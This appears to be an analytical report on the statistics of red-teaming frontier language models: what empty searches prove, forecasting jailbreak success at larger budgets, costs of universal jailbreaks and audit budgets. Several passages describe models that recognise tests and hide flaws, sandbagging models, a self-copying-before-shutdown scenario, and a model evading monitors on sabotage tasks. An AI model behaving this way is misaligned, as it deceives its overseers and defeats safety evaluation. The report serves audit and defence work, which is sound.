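A person can fix this by reading each flagged reply, only about two per sound model. Misses are harder to fix because they are scattered among the replies nobody reads. The team could read a random sample of those replies, or lower the judge's threshold for flagging and check more flags.

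### Models that recognise a test

Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research showing that leading models can detect to some extent when they are being evaluated, and can behave differently when they are. If a model identifies a share r of trials as tests and suppresses the flaw in all of them, the hit rate falls from q to q × (1 − r). With r at 90%, the 200 trials in the running example would miss 67% of flawed models, and the team would need about 2,000 trials to restore the original miss probability.

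That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model fails to recognize the test in a random tenth of trials. A team's trials tend to share features, such as an artificial setting or a familiar kind of question. If the model recognizes tests by one of those shared features, it will hide the flaw every time, and the search will have zero sensitivity at any budget. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that a flawed model would behave this way. The chance of a flaw is then 5.4% after 200 empty trials and still 5.3% after a million. If test recognition were impossible, it would be 0.2% after 200.

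Whether a search finds its target can depend on small details of the trials. In AISI's game, one of the sandbagging models underperformed on hacking tasks when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation, and did better when it had two. Auditors who kept to one format could have run any number of trials without seeing the contrast. In AuditBench, the chat-only agent rarely identified one behaviour, which was to give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. A tool that generated examples of the users the model had learned to expect raised the success rate to 14 or 15 out of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment, because some of those imagined users mentioned Anthropic. The agent needed a different kind of trial, and a larger budget for chat alone would have been mostly wasted.

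A model may also fail to notice the situation that the test depends on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits that ran scenarios twenty times. One scenario gave models a reason to copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored zero, but the transcripts show that they never considered copying themselves because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Twenty empty trials normally put a 95% upper bound of 14% on the hit rate. If a model noticed the conflict in only five of them, the bound on its hit rate when it does notice is 45%. If it never noticed, the trials give no bound. The team therefore has to read the transcripts to count the trials in which the model noticed the conflict.

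Planted flaws can show whether auditors miss behaviours that models hide when they recognise a test, but only if some of the planted models react to tests. AuditBench's models learned to deny their behaviours when questioned, but they still show them under test, so the sensitivities measured on them don't account for this problem. Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier models that researchers built to study awareness of evaluation. A team could give such a model a hidden behaviour that disappears whenever a prompt looks like a test, and see whether its auditors ever find it. If they never do, the team should make the trials more realistic before paying for more of them.

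## Can a small budget predict what a larger one would find?

A team with a few hundred results may want to predict what several thousand trials would find before paying for them. It may also want to predict what millions of users will trigger after release, at a scale no test can match.

The simplest forecast applies the average hit rate to every request, which can overestimate how many requests a larger budget would break. Suppose half of a set of harmful requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%, for an average of about 5%. If every request had that average rate, fewer than 1% would still be unbroken after 100 attempts each. With the actual rates, 45% would still be unbroken, nearly all of them from the harder half.

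### Why success climbs slowly

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, base a forecasting method called SABER on this variation. They assume that hit rates vary across requests according to a beta distribution. The earlier example of a flaw with an uncertain hit rate used the same mathematics, but here the spread describes real differences between requests. The method works as follows:

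1. The team makes n attempts on each request and counts the hits.
2. It finds the Beta(a, b) distribution that makes those counts most likely.
3. It uses a and b to predict the share of requests that will break within N attempts.

When N is large, the prediction is

share broken within N attempts ≈ 1 − Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The value of a determines how quickly the unbroken share shrinks.

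The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts follows a power law, even though each request's chance of staying unbroken falls exponentially. A request with hit rate q stays unbroken with probability (1 − q)^N, which falls very quickly once N is well above 1/q. The easy requests therefore break early, and those left after N attempts mostly have hit rates below about 1/N. If hit rates follow a beta distribution, the share of requests below that level is roughly proportional to N^(−a), so the unbroken share shrinks at the same rate.

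The version that usually predicted best starts from the share of requests still unbroken after the first n attempts:

unbroken after N = unbroken after n × (n/N)^a

Suppose 25% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and the exponent a is 0.37, the value Feng and colleagues fitted for one of their attacks. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 would multiply the unbroken share by 0.43, leaving about 11%. If every request had the same hit rate, the forecast unbroken share would instead be 0.25 to the tenth power, or about one in a million.

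Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request, then used samples of 100 attempts per request to predict success within 1,000 attempts. The predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. A naive method, which treats each request's success rate in the sample as its true rate, was wrong by 12.04 points. It does badly because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

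The average error makes SABER look a little better than it is. In six of the 12 combinations, more than 97% of requests broke within 1,000 attempts, so there was little room for error. In the worst case, SABER predicted that 17.5% of requests would remain unbroken, but only 11.4% did. Nine of the 12 forecasts of the share broken were too low and two were too high, so a developer relying on them would usually have underestimated the risk. In three combinations, the beta distribution was a marginal or poor fit to the data.

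A team can also solve the formula for the number of attempts an attacker needs, but the answer is very sensitive to a. In the example with 25% unbroken after 100 attempts, breaking 95% of requests takes about 7,700 attempts if a is 0.37 and more than 21,000 if it is 0.30. Feng and colleagues' estimates of this kind came within 20% of the truth. However, they extrapolated only a short way, using 200 attempts per request to predict totals of between 223 and 484.

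For estimating a, testing more requests can help more than making more attempts on each. In a simulation with a budget of 10,000 attempts, the most precise estimate of a came from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

The beta distribution also rules out the possibility that there is nothing to find. It never gives a request a hit rate of exactly zero, so the formula predicts that every request will eventually break. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a share u of requests can never break:

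share broken within N attempts ≈ (1 − u) × (1 − Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × N^(−a))

If u, the share of requests that can't break, is 20%, success can't exceed 80% at any budget. But the plain formula in the example predicts 89% after 1,000 attempts, and its prediction keeps rising with more attempts. A small sample may not show which is right, because a request with a hit rate of one in 10,000 has a 99% chance of failing 100 times in a row, just as a request that can't break would.

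If every attempt on every request fails, SABER's best-fitting distribution puts all its weight at zero, so the forecast is 0% whether the team made one attempt per request or 100.

### Forecasting before the first hit

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A team can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful reply to calculate how likely the model is to give it, even if that reply never appears during testing.

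Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they study how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

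The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten queries with the highest scores. It then fits a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger set of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, extreme values follow one of three distributions. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, is nearly straight on this scale.

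If the line holds, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the riskiest query's chance of producing the behaviour. Suppose p is one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. At 10,000 queries −log p should then be 2.67, which makes p about one in 460, and at 100,000 queries it should be 1.78, which makes p about one in 60. A team that sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

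The risk from many queries can also add up, even when no single query looks dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a hit and gets one reply, the chance of at least one hit is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the tail method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten riskiest, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

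Another of their tests is closer to an empty search, because no query in the initial sample had an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold. The team forecast how often later queries would exceed it. The tail method's forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the simpler method's by a factor of at least 2,000. The tail method is accurate enough to distinguish a failure expected once in 10,000 queries from one expected once in a million, but not to set a precise budget.

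The method works without hits only if the team can read the model's token probabilities, which a developer can do but an outside auditor often can't. It also calculates the probability of only one particular wording, although a harmful reply could take many forms. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies instead, their forecasts of whether the riskiest query's probability of producing a harmful reply would exceed 50% were correct in three quarters of cases. But that version needs hits. They sampled 100 replies to each query, or 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced a hit.

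The experiments also drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source, but real attackers change their queries in response to what the model does. A secret loyalty that appears only after a password might not affect the probabilities for ordinary queries, so extrapolating from them would miss it. Because a language model normally gives every string some probability above zero, such a forecast can show that a behaviour is very rare but not that it is absent.

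Wu and Hilton's earlier *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares ways to estimate how often a small model would choose one specified token as its most likely output. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then weights them to correct for the search, so an input that the search makes 100 times as likely as usual counts for a hundredth as much. Another approach extrapolates from the model's internal scores and can give an estimate even if no sampled input produces the output. Both did better than ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

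Forecasts can also help a red team choose which model to generate queries with. Jones and colleagues considered a choice between more queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Their forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

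### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

The methods above forecast one behaviour that the team has already named. The team may also want to know whether more testing would find kinds of failure it hasn't thought of.

I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. Software engineers now use it in fuzz testing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find any that make other software fail. The chance that the next trial shows a new kind of failure is approximately

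number of kinds seen exactly once / number of trials

If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 10,000 trials, the estimated chance that the next trial shows a new kind is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. Any of the 10,000 trials could have come last. If it had, it would have shown a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared in no other trial, which is true of 12 of the 10,000.

At a rate of 0.12%, the next new kind of failure should take about 830 trials to appear. That rate is the combined probability of all the unseen kinds, so it could come from one moderately rare failure or from hundreds of very rare ones. It also doesn't measure how serious those failures are.

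A related formula, which Good and Toulmin published in 1956, predicts how many new kinds a second batch of the same size would reveal. It takes the number of kinds seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. If 12 kinds were seen once, five twice and two three times, another 10,000 trials should reveal about 12 − 5 + 2 = 9 new kinds.

Predictions much beyond a doubling of effort can be wildly wrong, because each successive term grows with a higher power of the extra effort. For another 100,000 trials, the same counts give 120 − 500 + 2,000 = 1,620 new kinds. That contradicts the first estimate, since a 0.12% chance of finding a new kind per trial would produce at most 120.

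As with harmful requests, the easy software bugs turn up first, so new kinds of failure take more and more computing to find. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Böhme and Falk analysed fuzzing runs on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, fuzzing found the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more bug in the same time could require doubling the number of machines, and at that rate ten more bugs would take about 1,000 times as many.

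If the team has seen no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, whether it ran ten trials or 10,000. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) and later work address this by counting something more common than failures. A fuzzer, for example, can record which parts of a program each input reaches. If any new failure would also count as new behaviour, the chance of a new failure is at most the chance of new behaviour.

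A red team would need an equivalent for language models, but none is obvious. If it counts every differently worded reply as a new kind, almost every trial shows something new and the limit is close to 100%. If it sorts replies only into "refused" and "complied", the estimate soon drops to zero. Even with sensible categories, the limit may be loose. Suppose 10,000 trials produce no failures but 30 kinds of reply that each appear once. The limit is 0.3%, while the rule of three gives 0.03% if the trials are independent.

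The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume the search stays the same throughout. Many fuzzers save the inputs that reach new code and build later inputs from them, so their chance of finding a particular bug can rise during the search. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call the resulting error *adaptive bias*. They found that standard estimates substantially understated the remaining risk, and that a search might have to run orders of magnitude longer than those estimates suggested.

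A red team that learns from its results would have the same problem. Suppose it runs 9,000 trials, gets a new idea, and runs another 1,000. If 10 of the 12 kinds of failure seen once came from the last 1,000 trials, the new approach is finding new kinds about 1% of the time, about eight times the overall estimate of 0.12%. Testers who keep returning to failures they already know can also bias the estimate, because their repeats add trials without adding new kinds. The estimate then falls even though they have stopped exploring.

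### Attack rankings that change with the budget

A forecast also has to use results from the attack that would work best at the larger budget, which may not be the one that works best in a small test.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) compared 11 attack methods under the same limit on calls to the target model. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while BoN, which relies on repeated random variation, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, BoN led by 96.0% to 91.5%. On GPT-4o, however, TAP was still 30 percentage points ahead after 100 calls, so the number of calls at which one method overtakes another also depends on the target model.

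SABER helps explain such reversals. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random text changes did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but overtook it within 15 attempts. The fitted value of a was 0.37 for random changes and 0.16 for the trained model, so a tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share by 57% for random changes and 31% for the trained model.

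The choice of judge can also change how the methods rank. The table gives success rates against GPT-5 for the five multi-turn methods in *MT-JailBench*. The first column uses each method's original budget and judge, and the second gives all five the same small budget. In the last column, three judges must also agree that an attack succeeded.

| Method | Original budget and judge | Small shared budget | Small shared budget, three judges agree |
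|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81% | 46% | 11% |
| FITD | 71% | 65% | 8% |
| XTeaming | 57% | 32% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 18% |

Crescendo does almost as well without the larger budget, while CoA loses almost half its successes. When the judging is also stricter, CoA and FITD fall from the top two places to third and last. A team that used the first column to choose an attack would have picked one that does poorly under the team's own limits.

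The ranking of methods can also depend on which resource the team counts. In tests by He et al., ReNeLLM averaged only 3.9 calls to the target per request, but it made many more calls to the model that writes its prompts. Ehghaghi et al. measure total computation, which would include those calls. He et al. object that outsiders can't know how much computation a closed model uses, and that the same amount of computation can involve very different numbers of calls to the target. Calls matter to a real attacker because each one risks detection or a blocked account, but computation may matter more to an auditor with free access to the model.

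### Runs that end too soon

A team testing AI agents can increase its budget by giving each run more time as well as by adding runs. AISI's recent work suggests that many tests cut agents off too early.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and expert knowledge, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. These budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, and newer models generally made better use of them.

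AISI's summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Among models released over the past year, progress was about 60% faster at the higher limit. A test with a fixed limit can therefore understate both what a new model can do and how much it improves on the previous one.

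Repeating short runs can't always make up for a limit on run length. If an agent needs 10 million tokens to finish a task, it will get no hits in runs of 2.5 million, even if a team repeats them 1,000 times. Any forecast based only on the hit rate in those runs would be zero. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a budget among several shorter runs worked best for stand-alone questions and worst for tasks in which the agent builds on its earlier work, such as writing software.

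Not every test needs an enormous budget. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Models in the cyber tests were also told whether they had succeeded, so an attacker without such feedback might gain less from a larger budget.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scored them on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Restarting from scratch and keeping the best attempt gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget, because the best attempt is ten times as likely to come from the larger set. The agents improved throughout the range, but past a certain point they no longer gained faster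 than restarting would. If audits follow the same pattern, a team could stop extending runs and start new ones when progress slows to that rate.

AISI still lists forecasting large-budget runs from small-budget ones as an open question, and is developing methods to do it. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks. This check has to rule out other limits first. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a score can level off because the test limits turns or time, even though the model could have gone further.

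## How much effort do frontier models get now, and what has it found?

Reports of how hard people have searched frontier models give the effort in hours, prompts or dollars, which can rarely be converted into one another. AISI's jailbreaking team had been at work for two years by the end of 2025, so Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, overstates the problem when he says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that enormous effort goes into measuring what models can do and essentially none into measuring whether their safeguards hold. Still, few published searches include enough detail for an outsider to check the arithmetic, though FAR.AI's own leaderboard does.

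### What FAR.AI's search cost

FAR.AI first tested each of its 1,500 attacks, both random and expert-guided, on 40 harmful requests, eight in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack succeeded on at least four of the eight requests in a domain, FAR.AI tested it on 24 new requests in that domain. If it succeeded on half of those, FAR.AI tested it on the domain's full set of 72 and counted it as universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

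The early stages save many prompts and screen out few effective attacks. Running every attack on all 360 requests would take 540,000 prompts per model, while the first stage takes 60,000. An attack with a true success rate of 75% across requests has only a 2.7% chance of failing the first screen.

FAR.AI first tested every model with the same 60,000 prompts, then added more only for attacks that did well. The models that resisted every attack therefore received the fewest prompts. Sound models usually take the most trials, but that pattern depends on stopping at the first successful attack, which FAR.AI didn't do.

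FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The money spent divided by the number found averaged about $58 per jailbreak on Grok and $278 on Gemini, so FAR.AI must have spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. For cyberattacks alone, the average on Grok was $24 per jailbreak.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical report supports a narrower claim, because it counts an attack even if it is universal in only one domain, and none was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

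An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of the first. They imagine an attacker who works through the candidate attacks in random order, tries each on eight requests, and gives a longer test to any that succeed on at least half. The longer test has 103 requests, enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with a 5% risk of accepting a bad attack and a 20% risk of rejecting a good one. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

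price per attempt × attempts per candidate × (candidates / expected successes) × redundancy factor

"Expected successes" is the sum of each candidate's chance of passing both tests. The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful attacks overlap. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two attacks by dividing the number of components they share by the number of distinct components in the pair. If two attacks have four components each and share three, their overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Ten equally good attacks with an overlap of 0.6 between every pair count as only about 1.6 distinct attacks, which raises the estimated cost by a factor of 6.4.

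That correction is hard to justify for this attacker. Someone who tries candidates in random order takes as long on average to reach the first of ten successes whether the ten are near-copies or unrelated. Near-copies do make the estimated success rate less certain, and a developer may be able to block all ten with one fix. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, but Grok may have far fewer separate weaknesses.

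The next table gives the estimated cost of the first universal jailbreak, with and without the eight-request screen.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
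| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Screening cuts the cost of the search by a factor of about 5 to 11 wherever there is something to find. The two measures of cost also differ a good deal. For Grok in the cyber domain, the simple average is $24, while the estimate for a first success is $206.

### How an empty search gets a price

Timm and colleagues report a cost of "over $14,200" in every domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When no candidate succeeds, the expected number of successes is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so they replace the zero with 3, from the rule of three.

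The lower limit is therefore a third of the attacker's cost of testing the whole pool. By this reasoning, a search that costs $42,600 and finds nothing supports a lower limit of $14,200.

A limit of this kind depends as much on the tester's spending as on the model. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks and found nothing, the limit would have doubled. It would also double if the developer charged twice as much per prompt, though the safeguards would be no stronger. If the $5,000 search of Gemini had found nothing, it could have supported a limit of only about $1,700.

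Timm and colleagues interpret the figure as 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists. But the rule of three gives a lower bound on the average cost, and an individual attacker may spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, 63% of attackers would succeed before spending that much, and about one in 15 would succeed within the first $1,000.

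The calculation also assumes that the attacker uses FAR.AI's toolkit and that the candidates are independent. The redundancy factor can't be calculated without successes to compare, so the limit doesn't account for near-copies. The calculation treats the judge's verdicts as correct, although the judge missed about a quarter of the real jailbreaks in FAR.AI's own check.

A more basic problem with the $14,200 is that it is the published limit both for an attacker who drops hopeless candidates after an initial screen of eight requests and for one who gives every candidate all 103. According to the formula, the first attacker should pay far less. Timm and colleagues also varied the screen's length from zero to 30 requests, and the limit stayed between $13,900 and $14,200. The formula can give such a flat result only if nearly every candidate passes the screen, which can't be true of models that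 resisted the attacks so well.

If $14,200 is the limit without a screen, the formula gives 8/103 of that, or about $1,100, for an attacker whose screen rejects everything. If $14,200 is the limit with that screen, the limit without one should be about $183,000. The first possibility fits the prices better. With 1,000 random candidates, it implies about 41 cents per attempt and the second implies more than $5, while FAR.AI's spending on Gemini works out at no more than about 13 cents per prompt.

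The limit is also identical in all 12 combinations of model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, even though the formula uses each model's own price. The published calculation must include something missing from the printed formula.

This affects FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. A limit of $1,100 would still put the two resistant models above the other two, but only at about seven times Grok's median cost across the domains and about three times Gemini's. The true cost of breaking the resistant models could be far higher, or infinite, but the random search wouldn't have shown it.

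### What the expert attacks add

The expert-guided attacks are better evidence for a large gap. One experienced red-teamer built 500 combinations from the same components, and 385 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the rates were 46% for the expert's combinations and 1.8% for the random ones. All 500 failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the zero-hit bound, the expert's success rate on either model is at most about 0.6%.

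By that measure, the gap is at least 77-fold for Gemini and 129-fold for Grok. The 500 attacks share many components, so they amount to fewer than 500 independent trials, and the true lower bounds are smaller. This comparison still supports "a hundredfold" more directly than the dollar figures do.

The choice of method would have mattered a great deal in a short search. A team that stopped testing Gemini after 50 random attacks would have found nothing 40% of the time, while the expert would almost certainly have found a universal jailbreak within ten attacks.

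More skill of this kind doesn't widen the search, though. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, random and expert success rates rose and fell together closely (rank correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more often but didn't find new kinds. An expert search that finds nothing is therefore strong evidence about those kinds of weak point but weak evidence about any others. The expert also chose the 500 attacks without tailoring them to any model or domain, so an attacker concentrating on one model might do better.

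AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*, a profile of FAR.AI's chief executive, credits the organisation's red team with finding universal jailbreaks in models from all frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models no attack broke on the leaderboard. The profile doesn't name the jailbroken models, so they may not be the versions tested for the leaderboard. But FAR.AI evidently has methods that find more than the leaderboard's toolkit does, and it says it held some attacks back.

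### Results that change with the domain and the format

The weak models were harder to jailbreak for biology. Neither kind of search found a universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and none worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When FAR.AI sent biology requests without a jailbreak, screening outside the model blocked more than 80% of them on Grok and more than 97% on Gemini. That screening blocked no cyber requests on either model, so the developers had evidently put their effort into biology.

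From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks the expert found for biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. A team that tested only biology would have misjudged the change and could have reported an empty search and a clear improvement.

The format of a test can matter as much as its subject. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over more than 1,400 conversations. That averages about 2,000 single prompts but fewer than 100 conversations per model.

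Only a few percent of single-prompt attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models, but between 11% and 16% of attacks in conversation did. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversation. The rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell, from relatively high on single prompts to about 8% in conversation, the lowest of any model. The two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points for more than half the models.

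Changing a model's settings can have an effect of the same size. Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88% of conversational attacks with its reasoning mode off, the default setting, and about half as many with it on. A buyer who reads that a model passed a test therefore needs to know which settings the testers used.

Cisco's success rates of 11% to 16% for the Claude models don't contradict FAR.AI's zero for Fable 5. Cisco set a much lower bar for success than FAR.AI's standard for universal jailbreaks, and its results don't include Fable 5.

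### How the developers replied

Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, said people should not read FAR.AI's results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. He added that the company conducts extensive red-teaming and uses several layers of protection.

His point about severity has some merit, because FAR.AI's judge checks whether a reply is specific, usable and relevant to the harmful request, but not whether the instructions are correct or how much they would help someone. Timm and colleagues respond that jailbroken models used to lose some ability, but that recent research finds this loss disappearing as models improve. They also think any such loss is too small to explain the gap between the models. That is hard to dispute with hundreds of universal jailbreaks on one side and none on the other, though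 the gap doesn't show how dangerous any one of the jailbreaks was.

Anthropic said the findings reflected its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

### Hours to a first jailbreak

AISI measures the same thing in working time. In a December 2025 talk, Davies said that his team there needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests on one model, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories on the same model. He also said that among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

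Davies attributes the improvement to targeted work by developers and not to smarter models. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. A team therefore shouldn't assume that a more capable model is less likely to have a jailbreak, but evidence of new investment in a particular domain is a good reason to plan a longer search there.

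Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". If the team were equally likely to succeed in any hour of work, searching two equally resistant models once each would produce a gap as large as that between ten minutes and seven hours about one time in 20. A gap as large as that between ten minutes and five hours would occur slightly more often. Experts build on what they learn, so their times probably vary less than this. But the ten-minute figure is only the time the team took to apply a public attack it already knew worked, while the seven hours include finding a new one.

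In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported on tests of the four most-used chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini). According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, GAO investigators obtained a viable attack plan from each in under 12 hours. That time is an upper limit on the effort needed to find a failure, whereas an empty search gives a lower limit.

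GAO tested the consumer models available that spring and randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios. It needed only one usable plan from each, so its jailbreaks were not necessarily universal. Still, every chatbot produced a usable plan, including those of the two companies with clean records on FAR.AI's leaderboard. GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan, so we can't tell whether the better-defended ones took longer.

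### Thousands of hours with nothing found, then a hit

A long search that finds nothing can be followed by one that succeeds, as happened in Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In early 2025 the company reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype and that none had found a universal jailbreak. It then invited the public to attack a revised version, which refused fewer harmless requests. Over about a week, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

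The single success in the second round is consistent with the first round's result, so it doesn't mean that the first round was wrong or that the revision weakened the system. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate as high as one success every 1,000 hours. At that rate, the next 3,700 hours would produce three or four.

AISI's specialists also worked with Anthropic on the classifiers. Davies says they found and reported several attacks, which the two organisations then worked together to fix. In 2026, AISI researchers reported an automated search that produced universal jailbreaks against the classifiers. The search adapts to the target's replies, and Timm and colleagues left methods of that kind out of their toolkit.

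The red-teaming programme behind Constitutional Classifiers++, the 2026 successor, ran for about 1,700 hours, and no participant found a strategy that met the programme's standard on all eight queries. On its own, that result is compatible with a success rate as high as one every 570 hours, so it is weaker evidence than the 3,000 unsuccessful hours of the year before, although the new defence may well be stronger. Hours are also hard to compare between programmes, because a campaign with hundreds of volunteers includes many hours from people with little chance of success, and a specialist team may do more in a day.

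The table shows how much testers can establish in a fixed amount of time, assuming the same chance of success in every hour. The last column represents one person working full time for four weeks.

| Average time to a universal jailbreak | Chance that 10 hours find nothing | Chance that 160 hours find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 hours | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 7 hours | 24% | under 0.1% |
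| 1,000 hours | 99% | 85% |

Four weeks of expert time would have been ample for models like those AISI was testing in 2025. But the same effort would probably have found nothing in a system as resistant as the 2025 classifiers may have been to their volunteer attackers, and an auditor would have learned little from that result.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". It gives no hours, attempts or costs for the jailbreak testing, and refers readers to the full system card, the longer safety document that accompanies a release.

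Some of OpenAI's testing was regression testing, which checked that jailbreaks found in earlier periods no longer worked. These trials show whether old fixes have held, but they add almost nothing to the chance of finding a new jailbreak, so a reader would have to separate them from new attacks before calculating what an empty result means. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attack systems.

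The overview does give the size of a different kind of test, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in it as its predecessor. A sample that large can measure the rate of a fairly common behaviour well. If a behaviour had never appeared in it, the rule of three would put its rate on similar tasks below about one in 18,000.

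But the value of a large task count depends on how well the monitor detects the behaviour in question. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. It concludes that the field needs ways of auditing a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning. The 54,000-task test could have close to zero sensitivity to this kind of hidden behaviour.

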